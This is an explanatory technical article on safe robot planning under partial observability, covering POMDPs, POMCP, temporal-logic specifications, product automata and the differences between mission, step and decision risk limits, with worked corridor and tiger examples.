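# Safety constraints in planning under partial observability: how robots can be kept within temporal-logic and risk limits

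## How a robot plans when it cannot observe everything

Robots often have to plan under partial observability, which means choosing actions when sensors do not reveal the exact situation. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives the examples of an underwater vehicle that must reach a destination without knowing the currents that push it, and a robot arm that must lift an oil container without knowing how full it is. Such a robot has to finish its task and stay out of danger using an estimate that may be wrong. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

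The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it over the following decades. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that work to artificial intelligence, and opens with the example of a robot lost in an office building. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), a planner that can handle very large problems. Later researchers have repeatedly extended POMCP with safety requirements.

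### The parts of a POMDP

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot stands at a fork. A short corridor leads to its goal at a cost of 2, but with probability 0.1 the corridor is hazardous (there may be a spill on the floor, say), and a robot that enters a hazardous corridor comes to harm. A detour costs 10 and is safe. Before it commits itself the robot may look down the corridor as often as it likes. Each look costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, independently of the other looks. Written as a POMDP, the problem has six components:

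- The states S are the possible situations. Here a state combines the robot's position (at the fork, at the goal, in the hazard) with the condition of the corridor (clear or hazardous). The robot knows its position but not the condition.
- The actions A are to look, to take the corridor and to take the detour.
- The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Looking changes nothing. The detour always leads to the goal, and the corridor leads to the goal if it is clear and into the hazard if it is not.
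- The observations O are what the sensors can return, here the readings "clear" and "hazard".
- The observation function Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. After a look it is 0.9 for the correct reading and 0.1 for the wrong one.
- The reward function R(s, a) scores each action. Costs are negative rewards, so the three actions earn −1, −2 and −10.

Finally, the model includes a probability distribution over the starting states and often a discount factor γ below one. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total reward finite when the task has no fixed end.

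The "Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the observation depends only on the action and the resulting state. This assumption makes the looks independent. If a smear on the lens corrupted every look in the same way, the model as written would be wrong, and the designer would have to include the smear in the state.

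### The belief and its support

Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state given all actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor Z weights each of these probabilities by how likely the observation would be in that state, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to one.

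At the fork, the sum is trivial because looking does not move the robot or the hazard. The robot starts with a hazard probability of 0.1 and reads "clear". A hazardous corridor produces that reading with probability 0.1, for a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A clear one produces it with probability 0.9, for a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The new hazard probability is 0.01 / 0.82, or 0.0122. A second "clear" reading lowers it to 0.0014. Each "clear" reading divides the odds of a hazard by nine, from 1:9 to 1:81 to 1:729, so the probability keeps falling but never reaches zero. Each "hazard" reading multiplies the odds by nine, so a single alarm at the outset raises the hazard probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

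Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the robot also moves. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to be in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After one attempt, if it does not see the goal, its beliefs for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably in square four, at the eastern end, though it has only observed that it is not at the goal.

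The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. In the four-square example, the robot always sees the goal when it is on the goal square, so the support excludes that square whenever the goal is out of sight. At the fork, the support contains both "clear" and "hazardous" however many times the robot looks, because either condition can produce either reading. To update the support, the robot collects every state that its action could reach from the current support, then keeps those that could have produced the observation. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives this rule in full. The rule depends only on which probabilities are zero, not on their exact values. Supports are useful because a finite model has only finitely many of them, though it has infinitely many beliefs, and because whether a robot can meet certain requirements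 with probability one depends on the support alone, an earlier result on which the paper relies.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the belief. It could also use the history, the full record of actions and observations, but the history grows at every step, while the belief stays the same size. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail of the past would improve the robot's knowledge of the present state. Acting on only the most probable state does lose information. At the fork, that state is "clear" from the outset, so a robot that relied on it alone would go straight in.

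The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. The best achievable value from a belief b satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V*(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the reward of action a averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after observation o. Looking earns −1 and brings the robot no nearer to the goal, but the second term can make it worthwhile because the new belief may allow a better next decision. The formalism therefore needs no separate category for information-gathering actions.

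The tiger problem, a well-known problem related to the corridor example, shows what an optimal policy looks like. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should keep listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then open the opposite door. When they reduced the reliability of listening to 65%, the required difference rose to five.

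### Offline and online planning

Solving Bellman's equation exactly is feasible only for small problems. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, cite results showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete with a fixed number of steps, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely, and undecidable with an unlimited number, which means no algorithm can solve every case. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, a four-step plan must name an action for each of 15 points (one at the start, then one for every sequence of readings), so with three actions to choose from there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. Exact algorithms discard most candidates early, but Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, still put the limit for these algorithms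 at a few dozen states.

Offline planning computes a policy for all beliefs, or a representative sample of them, before the robot moves. During operation, the robot only updates its belief and looks up the action. Sampling beliefs made this practical for larger models. Kurniawati credits point-based value iteration, a 2003 algorithm, with the first good results on a problem with 870 states, when most benchmarks had fewer than 30, but the computation took about 50 hours. Another drawback, which Ross and colleagues stress, is that a small change in the environment's dynamics requires computing the whole policy again.

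Online planning computes only the next action from the current belief, then executes it, observes, updates the belief and repeats. The planner can ignore situations the robot is not in and can adapt to a changed map or a new task, but it must finish within the time between two actions. Its natural data structure is a tree that branches on each possible action and then on each possible observation, and a complete tree soon becomes unmanageably large. PocMan, a partially observable version of Pac-Man that Silver and Veness used as a test, has 4 actions and 1,024 observations, which makes 4,096 branches after one step and nearly 17 million after two.

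### How POMCP works

POMCP builds only the small part of this tree that looks promising in random simulations. It needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Each node of the tree represents a history h and stores a visit count N(h), a value estimate V(h) and a set of particles. Each particle is one sampled state, and the set approximates a belief because the share of particles in a state approximates that state's probability. Planning repeats the following cycle, often many thousands of times per action.

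1. Draw one particle from the root of the tree and treat it as the true state for the length of this simulation.
2. While the simulation is inside the existing tree, choose the action with the largest value of V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)), where ha is the history extended by action a. This is the upper-confidence rule. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them.
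3. Pass the state and the action to the simulator, and follow the branch for the observation that comes back.
4. On reaching a history outside the tree, add one node for it, then continue with a simple default policy, such as random actions, until discounting makes further rewards negligible. This last stretch is called a rollout.
5. Back up the result. Every node on the path gains a visit, and its value moves to the new average of all returns that have passed through it. The simulated states join the particle sets of the histories they visited.

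When time runs out, the robot executes the action with the highest value, not counting the bonus, and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the planner discards the rest of the tree. It can add more particles by drawing old ones, simulating the executed action from each, and keeping only the results whose simulated observation matches the real one.

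At the fork, this filter reproduces Bayes' rule by counting. About 100 of 1,000 particles are hazardous. After a real "clear" reading, about 810 of the 900 clear particles and 10 of the 100 hazardous ones survive, which gives a hazard probability of 10/820, again 0.0122. The filter can fail when the true probability is too small for the number of particles. Suppose the planner draws 1,000 fresh particles from the exact belief after two "clear" readings, in which the hazard has probability 0.0014. The chance that none of them is hazardous is about one in four. If that happens, the particle set has a smaller support than the belief it represents, and the corridor will be safe in every simulation. Further readings cannot correct this, because a later "hazard" reading only selects the clear particles for which the simulated sensor gave a false alarm.

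Silver and Veness call this particle deprivation and counter it by adding randomly altered particles. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) point out in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* that even a planner that checks its actions against a list of safe belief supports can allow a dangerous action if its particles miss the unsafe states.

POMCP has a strong record of earning reward. Silver and Veness tested it on rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover must find out which rocks are worth sampling. On a version with 247,808 states and one second of planning per action, POMCP scored 20.0, against 21.6 for an offline planner that had about 1,000 seconds of preparation and an exact, compact description of the problem. With four seconds per action, POMCP matched the offline planner's score. On a version with over seven million states, too large for the offline planner, POMCP scored 15.3,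 about twice the score of rollouts without a search tree.

Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit, provided that the belief at the root is correct. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) gives the usual Monte Carlo rate for sampling error, one over the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) supplied the first probabilistic bounds on the error after a finite number of simulations. They had to replace the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a power of the visit count, so the bounds hold for their corrected variant and not for POMCP as robots commonly run it. The bounds also apply to expected reward, not to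 the chance of an accident.

### Why a collision penalty is not a limit

Subtracting a penalty for every collision does not cap a reward-maximising planner's risk, because an optimal planner will accept a likely collision if the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose that the robot at the fork loses an extra 100 for entering the hazard. Once it has finished looking, it will prefer the corridor to the detour at any hazard probability below 8%, because the corridor's reward is otherwise 8 higher. If the detour reduced the reward by 50, the same penalty would let the robot accept any probability below 48%, though nobody chose either limit. In the tiger problem, the optimal policy opens a door on a lead of two readings, which by Bayes' rule means that about 3% of openings meet the tiger; with the less reliable sensor and a lead of five, it is about 4%, though the penalty is still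 100. Sheng and colleagues describe a POMCP robot in a grid world that earns 1,000 at its goal, loses 1 per step and 5 per collision, and overshoots one move in five. If a move hits an obstacle only when the robot overshoots, its expected collision penalty is no larger than the penalty for one extra step, and in the run they show, the robot slides into an obstacle. Raising the penalty makes accidents rarer, but to find out how rare, the designer has to compute the resulting policy's failure probability, which the penalty was supposed to control. Published reward functions suggest that designers seldom check. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and proposed sanity checks, one of which compares the risk that a reward function tolerates with the risk that people would accept. Most of the reward functions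 they tested failed it.

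## Writing safety requirements in temporal logic

A specification defines which behaviours are acceptable, whereas a penalty in a reward function leaves the acceptable risk implicit. When there is a specification, the reward only ranks the behaviours that meet it. Roboticists often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

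### Formulas about runs

LTL starts from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is at the charger" that are either true or false in each state. A labelling function L gives the set of propositions that are true in a state. As the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it produces a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula separates the acceptable sequences from the rest. Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies), and with four temporal operators. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the operators as follows:

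- X φ ("next") holds at a step if φ holds at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at a step if ψ holds then or later, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. It is short for true U φ.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step. It is short for ¬F ¬φ.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. A few patterns cover most robot tasks:

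| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoidance: never enter the unsafe area | G ¬unsafe |
| Reach-avoid: reach the goal, and stay out of the unsafe area until then | ¬unsafe U goal |
| Ordered goals: visit A, and only then B | (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
| Recurrence: visit the charger infinitely often | G F charger |
| Persistence: reach C and stay there | F G c |
| Response: answer every request | G (request ⇒ F answer) |

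Recurrence (G F c) and persistence (F G c) differ only in the order of their two operators. A robot that shuttles between C and the charger for ever satisfies G F c but not F G c. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) calls recurrence a surveillance property and persistence a stability property.

A formula can easily require less than its author intended. The reach-avoid formula in the table allows the robot to enter the unsafe area once it has reached the goal. To forbid that, a designer must write G ¬unsafe ∧ F goal. For three ordered goals, Tumova and colleagues give the pattern (¬c U b) ∧ (¬b U a), which fixes the order but does not require the robot to visit C unless the designer adds F c. They also mistakenly write ¬G epoxy instead of G ¬epoxy in their survey's example of an office robot that must keep off an epoxy floor. The first formula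 only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment, so a robot could cross the floor every day and still comply.

The meaning of "next" also depends on how the designer divides continuous motion into steps. The same example includes G (kitchen ⇒ X room), which is intended to mean that the robot goes to the meeting room straight after the kitchen. It does mean this if a new step begins whenever the labels change. If the steps are ticks of a clock, the robot has to be in the meeting room one tick after it enters the kitchen. Clock ticks can also miss violations, because the sequence doesn't record a robot cutting across a corner of the unsafe area between two ticks.

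### Safety, liveness and standing still

The formula G ¬unsafe is a safety property. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing the robot does later can repair the violation. F goal is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, since the robot might still reach the goal afterwards. Recurrence and persistence are also liveness properties. Reach-avoid combines the two kinds, so a run can fail at a definite step by entering the unsafe area before reaching the goal, or by continuing forever without reaching it.

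A robot can often satisfy a pure avoidance requirement by doing nothing, although an underwater vehicle that does nothing in a current may drift into danger. At the fork, a robot that looks down the corridor forever satisfies G ¬unsafe with probability one. A planner's success rate on an avoidance requirement therefore means little unless we know what else the robot had to do. Adding the liveness requirement F goal rules out waiting forever but sets no deadline, so a robot that looks a million times before moving to the goal still satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 60 seconds" is stronger, and the deadline makes it a safety requirement because a finite run can violate it.

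### Finite runs, time bounds and distances

Many missions end, and finite-trace LTL applies the same operators to finite runs, so "always" means "until the end of the run". Zhou and colleagues point out that this reduces the problem to reaching a suitable state once, whereas recurrence and persistence need full LTL. On a finite run, recurrence (G F charger) and persistence (F G charger) are equivalent, since both hold exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last step. Co-safe LTL keeps infinite runs but contains only formulas that a finite beginning of the run can establish, such as F goal or ¬unsafe U goal. It excludes G ¬unsafe, since no finite beginning guarantees that the robot will stay safe.

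Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to real-valued signals in continuous time. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the formula

G₍₀,₆₀₎ (d_obstacle − 0.5 ≥ 0) ∧ F₍₀,₆₀₎ (1 − d_goal ≥ 0)

requires the robot to keep half a metre from the obstacle for a minute and to come within a metre of the goal during that minute. STL also measures by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula, a quantity known as robustness. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, "eventually" the largest, and "and" the smaller of its two parts. If the robot comes no closer than 0.7 m to the obstacle and gets to within 0.4 m of the goal, the parts are worth 0.2 and 0.6, so the robustness is 0.2. An error of less than 0.2 m in every position would leave the formula satisfied.

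This extra detail makes verification and synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally decidable for LTL and generally undecidable for STL. Metric interval temporal logic is a compromise that adds time windows to LTL but keeps propositions that are either true or false. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to POMDPs and counts time in discrete steps. The paper's example requires repeated visits to two places within set time windows, and a missed deadline sends the run to a state from which it can never satisfy the formula.

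### From a formula to an automaton

A planner that chooses actions from the current belief cannot directly use a requirement on whole runs. The standard remedy is an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one by one and remembers only what matters for the formula. For G ¬spill ∧ F goal, three automaton states are enough:

- q₀, the starting state, means that the robot has met no spill and has not yet reached the goal.
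- q₁ means that it has met no spill and has reached the goal.
- q₂ means that it has been in a spill.

A label that contains "spill" moves the automaton to q₂ from any state, and the automaton never leaves q₂. A label that contains "goal" but not "spill" moves it from q₀ to q₁. Every other label leaves it where it is. The automaton accepts a run if the run visits q₁ infinitely often. Since the only way out of q₁ leads to q₂, an accepted run must reach q₁ and stay there. An automaton that accepts runs that visit chosen states infinitely often is called a Büchi automaton, and an algorithm can translate any LTL formula into one.

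Some of these translations produce a nondeterministic automaton, which has to guess between possible next states. For F G c, a Büchi automaton guesses when the robot has entered C for good. If the robot moves randomly, whether that guess is right depends on movements that haven't happened yet. Many constructions for probabilistic models therefore use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has only one possible next state at each step. It accepts a run if certain states occur only finitely often and certain others infinitely often. For F G c, two states are enough. The automaton is in the first whenever the robot is outside C and in the second whenever the robot is in C, and it accepts if the first occurs only finitely often and the second infinitely often.

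In the worst case, the size of a Büchi automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and the size of a Rabin automaton grows doubly exponentially. Practical formulas usually produce much smaller automata. *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) translates a surveillance task with eight propositions into a Rabin automaton with only seven states.

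### The product POMDP

The product POMDP tracks the states of the robot's model and the automaton together. In a variant of the fork example, the robot can drive through the spill and continue to the goal, but it cannot look first, which keeps the model small. There are four states: fork, dry (in the corridor on a dry floor), spill (in the corridor on the spill) and goal. From the fork, the corridor action leads to "dry" with probability 0.9 and to "spill" with probability 0.1. A second move leads from either state to the goal, while the detour leads there directly from the fork. The sensors detect whether the robot is at the fork, in the corridor or at the goal, but not whether the floor is wet.

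Each product state is a pair (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. The transition probabilities are

T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the automaton's transition rule. The robot moves as before, and the automaton reads the label of the state that the robot enters. Of the twelve possible pairs, the robot can reach five:

| Product state | Through the corridor | By the detour |
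|---|---|---|
| (fork, q₀) | (dry, q₀) with probability 0.9, (spill, q₂) with probability 0.1 | (goal, q₁) |
| (dry, q₀) | (goal, q₁) | – |
| (spill, q₂) | (goal, q₂) | – |
| (goal, q₁) | stays | stays |
| (goal, q₂) | stays | stays |

The original model has one goal state, which doesn't record how the robot got there. The product has two, (goal, q₁) for a robot that avoided the spill and another for a robot that entered it. The requirement "never enter the spill and eventually reach the goal" therefore becomes "reach (goal, q₁)". A robot that takes the detour does this with probability 1, and one that takes the corridor does it with probability 0.9. For formulas that need infinite runs, the condition depends on which product states recur, and planners can search for policies that make the right ones recur with high probability.

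Published definitions differ in when the automaton reads a label. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the label of the state the robot is leaving, so its automaton lags one step behind. *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) also uses that label for transitions, but it has already used the first label to set the starting state, so its product, taken literally, reads that label twice. This doesn't affect the result for the spill formula, but it gives the wrong result for X goal when the robot reaches the goal at the second step.

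The product multiplies the number of states, so it is best avoided where possible. Bouton and colleagues observe that a formula with a single "until" or "eventually" needs no automaton. For ¬spill U goal, the designer can end every run at the first visit to the spill or the goal and check which one the robot reached.

### When the robot cannot tell whether a proposition holds

Everything so far applies equally to a robot that knows its state. Under partial observability, the automaton state may also be hidden. Bouton and colleagues do not assume that the robot can observe the labels, and they define the belief over pairs of robot state and automaton state. In the example, a robot that has come through the corridor sees that it is at the goal, and its belief assigns probability 0.9 to (goal, q₁) and 0.1 to (goal, q₂). No later observation distinguishes the two, so the robot never learns whether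 it satisfied or violated the specification.

Persistence raises a similar problem. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that a robot cannot reliably detect when it has entered the set of states where it will remain, and that it can only compute the probability that it has.

Hidden states can also make it impossible to satisfy a specification with probability one. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot that must visit certain states infinitely often. In one state it has to take a particular action, but in another state that looks the same, that action leads into a trap. If the robot always knew its state, it could succeed with probability one from either, but no belief-based policy can do this once the belief support contains both states.

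Another approach is to write requirements about the belief, which the robot always knows. *Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) introduced a logic whose formulas can combine conditions on the true state with conditions on the belief, such as "the entropy of the belief is below 0.3 bits" (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). A designer can then write "keep measuring until the estimate is good enough" or "if a survivor is here with probability 0.9, carry the survivor out". This logic has no "always" operator, so it cannot require a robot to always avoid something. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) adds that operator.

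A run can satisfy a formula about the state while violating one about the belief, or the reverse. Suppose the robot that may look down the corridor before it enters is given either G ¬spill or G (P(spill) ≤ 0.05), where P(spill) is the belief's probability that the robot is currently on a spill. After one "clear" reading, the probability of a spill is 0.0122. A robot that then enters always satisfies the belief formula, but in 1.2% of such runs it crosses a spill and violates the state formula. If the first reading is "hazard" and the robot enters anyway, P(spill) is 0.5 and the robot violates the belief formula, although in half of those runs the floor is dry and the state formula holds. The state formula concerns whether harm occurs, while the belief formula concerns whether the robot had good enough information when it acted.

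The belief formula also limits the risk at each step separately. A robot that runs an independent 5% risk at each of 20 steps satisfies the formula, yet has a 64% chance of entering a spill at least once. To limit the total risk, a designer can apply the threshold to the probability of q₂ in the product belief, because q₂ records any past violation.

Jones and colleagues tested their logic on a simulated rescue robot that had to find survivors in two rooms and move them to safety. Over 250 trials, they compared a robot that changed rooms on a fixed schedule with one that changed rooms when its uncertainty fell below a threshold. The threshold robot's formula held with an average probability of 0.992, computed from its own observations, and all survivors were safe at the end of 91.6% of trials. For the fixed schedule, the figures were 0.855 and 86%. Jones and colleagues take the closeness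 of the two measures as a sign that the computed probability is useful. For the threshold robot, however, that probability implied a failure rate below 1%, while over 8% of trials failed. The computed probability is therefore a poor substitute for the success rate when failures are meant to be rare.

For robots that move continuously, the belief is often a Gaussian distribution with a mean (the estimated position) and a covariance (the uncertainty). Vasile and colleagues defined Gaussian distribution temporal logic for this case and tested it on a real wheeled robot that patrolled between two regions, with noisy position measurements from four cameras. The formula limited the uncertainty throughout, with a stricter limit in two corridors, and the robot met it in all 24 patrol cycles. This is modest evidence, because a robot that failed one cycle in ten would get through 24 independent cycles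 about 8% of the time. More importantly, "avoid the obstacle" was a condition on the estimated position alone. If the estimate lies 0.1 m outside the straight edge of a large obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, it satisfies the condition even though the robot is inside the obstacle with probability 0.42. The separate limits on uncertainty only reduce this problem, because they do not depend on the distance to the obstacle.

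Risk signal temporal logic combines the two. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions of the form "the robot is on the safe side of this line with probability at least 1 − τ". With τ = 0.05, the estimate has to be at least 1.64 standard deviations from the line, which is 0.82 m in the example above. A robot can meet such a condition by moving away from the line or by improving its estimate. In two of the paper's simulations, the robot improved its estimate first, although neither formula specified gathering information. In one, the gap between two obstacles was too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the robot first went to a bright area where its sensors worked better. In the other, the formula required the robot to stay in its starting region and move slowly until its uncertainty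 was low, and eventually to reach a goal. The robot moved slowly towards the brighter part of the region for 12 steps and then sped up.

These plans assume that every future measurement will equal its predicted value. Real measurements shift the estimate, and a shift can violate a formula that the plan satisfied by only a small margin, such as the second plan's robustness of 0.0047.

Any formula about the belief also relies on the belief being correct. If a particle set has lost all its hazardous particles, the estimated P(spill) is zero, so the robot can drive into the spill and still satisfy G (P(spill) ≤ 0.05).

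## Kinds of safety guarantee and which can be computed

A robot with noisy sensors can rarely meet its specification on every run, so its designer must decide how reliably it has to do so. A limit such as "a risk of at most 1%" is ambiguous, because the 1% can apply to a whole mission, to each step, to each choice of action or to an average over time. These versions permit very different behaviour, and for some of them no algorithm can determine in every case whether a suitable policy exists.

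### Definitions

Let Uₜ be the event that the robot is in an unsafe state at step t. Its probability depends on the policy and the initial belief.

- Almost-sure safety: the probability that Uₜ ever occurs is zero.
- Mission limit: the probability that Uₜ occurs at least once during the mission is at most δ.
- Step limit: P(Uₜ) ≤ δ for every step t, where the designer computes each probability before the mission starts.
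- Decision limit: P(Uₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) ≤ δ whenever the robot takes action aₜ after history hₜ. The robot computes this probability from its current belief.
- Long-run average: with probability one, the share of unsafe steps is at most δ in the limit, as the run grows without end.
- Expected-cost constraint: E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ C, where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor (γ = 1 means no discounting).

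Mission, step and decision limits are all chance constraints, since each caps a probability of failure, but published names for them vary. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, contrast "pointwise-in-time" guarantees, which hold separately at each moment, with guarantees over a finite horizon. They also distinguish POMDP planners that constrain an expected cost from those that bound the probability of a violation. Chatterjee and Chmelík, in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, define the long-run average using rewards between 0 and 1. If safe steps earn 1 and unsafe steps earn 0, an average reward of at least 0.95 means that at most 5% of steps are unsafe in the long run.

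### What each guarantee implies for a whole mission

Almost-sure safety implies all the other guarantees, provided that only unsafe states carry a cost. To show how much weaker the others can be, the table gives the highest probability of at least one unsafe step in a 100-step mission under each guarantee.

| Guarantee | Highest mission risk it allows |
|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | 0 |
| Mission limit of 0.01 | 0.01 |
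| Decision limit of 0.01, if the robot notices failures | 0.634 |
| Step limit of 0.01 | 1 |
| At most 5% of steps unsafe | 1 |
| Expected number of unsafe steps at most 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.95 | 1 |

A mission limit implies a step limit with the same δ, because being unsafe at step t is one way to fail the mission. A step limit does not imply a mission limit with the same δ. If the robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps, it stays safe for the whole mission with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. To stay safe throughout with probability 0.99, it would need a risk of about 0.0001 per step.

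Partial observability often makes failures at different steps dependent. Suppose a robot is unsafe only when its lens is smeared, one mission in 100 starts with a smear, and the smear stays. The risk is 0.01 at every step, but the same missions fail at every step, so the mission risk is also 0.01. At the other extreme, suppose a door hits the robot at exactly one of the 100 steps, and each step is equally likely. The risk at each step is again 0.01, but every mission fails.

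A decision limit rules out the slamming door if the robot notices hits. After one step without a hit, the risk at the next step is 1/99, which exceeds 0.01. More generally, a robot that notices its failures and keeps to a decision limit of δ avoids failure for N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ, whether or not the steps are independent. No such formula exists for pointwise guarantees in continuous time, since even a short mission contains infinitely many moments.

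A limit on the average share of unsafe steps guarantees little about a single mission. A limit of 5% over 1,000 steps allows 50 unsafe steps, which may all come in a row. A long-run average does not constrain the early part of a run, so the robot may spend its first million steps in the unsafe area if it then stays out. Even an average of zero allows infinitely many violations if they become rare enough, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Such limits suit gradual harms like wear or noise better than collisions, although some methods for avoiding moving obstacles guarantee only an average.

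An expected-cost constraint can be as strong as a mission limit or much weaker, depending on the costs. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A limit of 0.01 on this cost therefore implies a mission limit of 0.01. The reverse holds only if the run ends at the first failure. A robot that fails in 1% of missions and then spends 500 steps in the unsafe area has an expected cost of 5. Discounting weakens the constraint. With γ = 0.95, a failure at step 100 counts for only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.0059, so a robot that is certain to fail at that step would satisfy the limit of 0.01. If costs reflect severity, the constraint treats a certain scratch that costs 1 the same as a 1% chance of a crash that costs 100, because both have an expected cost of 1.

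### The corridor under different limits

The fork example from the first section shows how a plan can meet one of the mission and decision limits but break the other. The corridor is hazardous with probability 0.1, each look is right 90% of the time, and the detour is safe. Suppose the robot enters the corridor only after a fixed number of "clear" readings in a row, and takes the detour as soon as it reads "hazard".

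| "Clear" readings required | Share of missions that cross | Mission risk | Risk at the moment of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.0122 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |

If the robot looks once, it comes to harm only when the corridor is hazardous and the reading is wrong, so the mission risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The risk at the moment of crossing is higher because it excludes the missions in which the robot took the detour. A mission limit of 0.01 therefore permits crossing after one "clear" reading, but a decision limit of 0.01 forbids it. The step limit also permits crossing here, because the designer computes it before the robot has looked.

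This matters for online planners, which replan after every observation. Before the robot looks, the plan "look once and cross if clear" meets the mission limit. After a "clear" reading, the risk for the rest of the mission is 0.0122. If the planner applies the same limit again from its new belief, it rejects the plan it has just begun, so reapplying the limit at every step is a stricter requirement than applying it once to the whole mission.

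A mission limit matches what an operator of many robots would count, such as one accident per 100 trips. However, it lets safe missions offset dangerous decisions. With a mission limit of 0.1, the robot may ignore its sensor and always cross, even after a "hazard" reading raises the probability of a hazard to 0.5. A decision limit of 0.1 would forbid that crossing. Almost-sure safety forbids crossing no matter how many times the robot looks, because the hazard always stays in the belief support.

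### Why almost-sure avoidance depends only on the belief support

A short argument shows why the support settles the question of almost-sure safety in every POMDP. Take any policy that chooses actions from the history, and let r(s) be the probability that the robot ever becomes unsafe if it starts in state s. The risk from belief b is then

Σₛ b(s) r(s).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when r(s) = 0 for every state with b(s) > 0. The policy is therefore almost surely safe from b if and only if it is almost surely safe from every other belief with the same support.

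For avoidance, the robot can also choose its actions from the support alone. A support is winning if some policy is almost surely safe from it. That policy's first action must lead to another winning support whatever the robot observes, because otherwise the robot could, with positive probability, reach a support from which every policy risks failure. The robot can therefore store one such action for each winning support and track only the support. Its support then remains winning and never contains an unsafe state. Shielding is based on computing the winning supports in advance.

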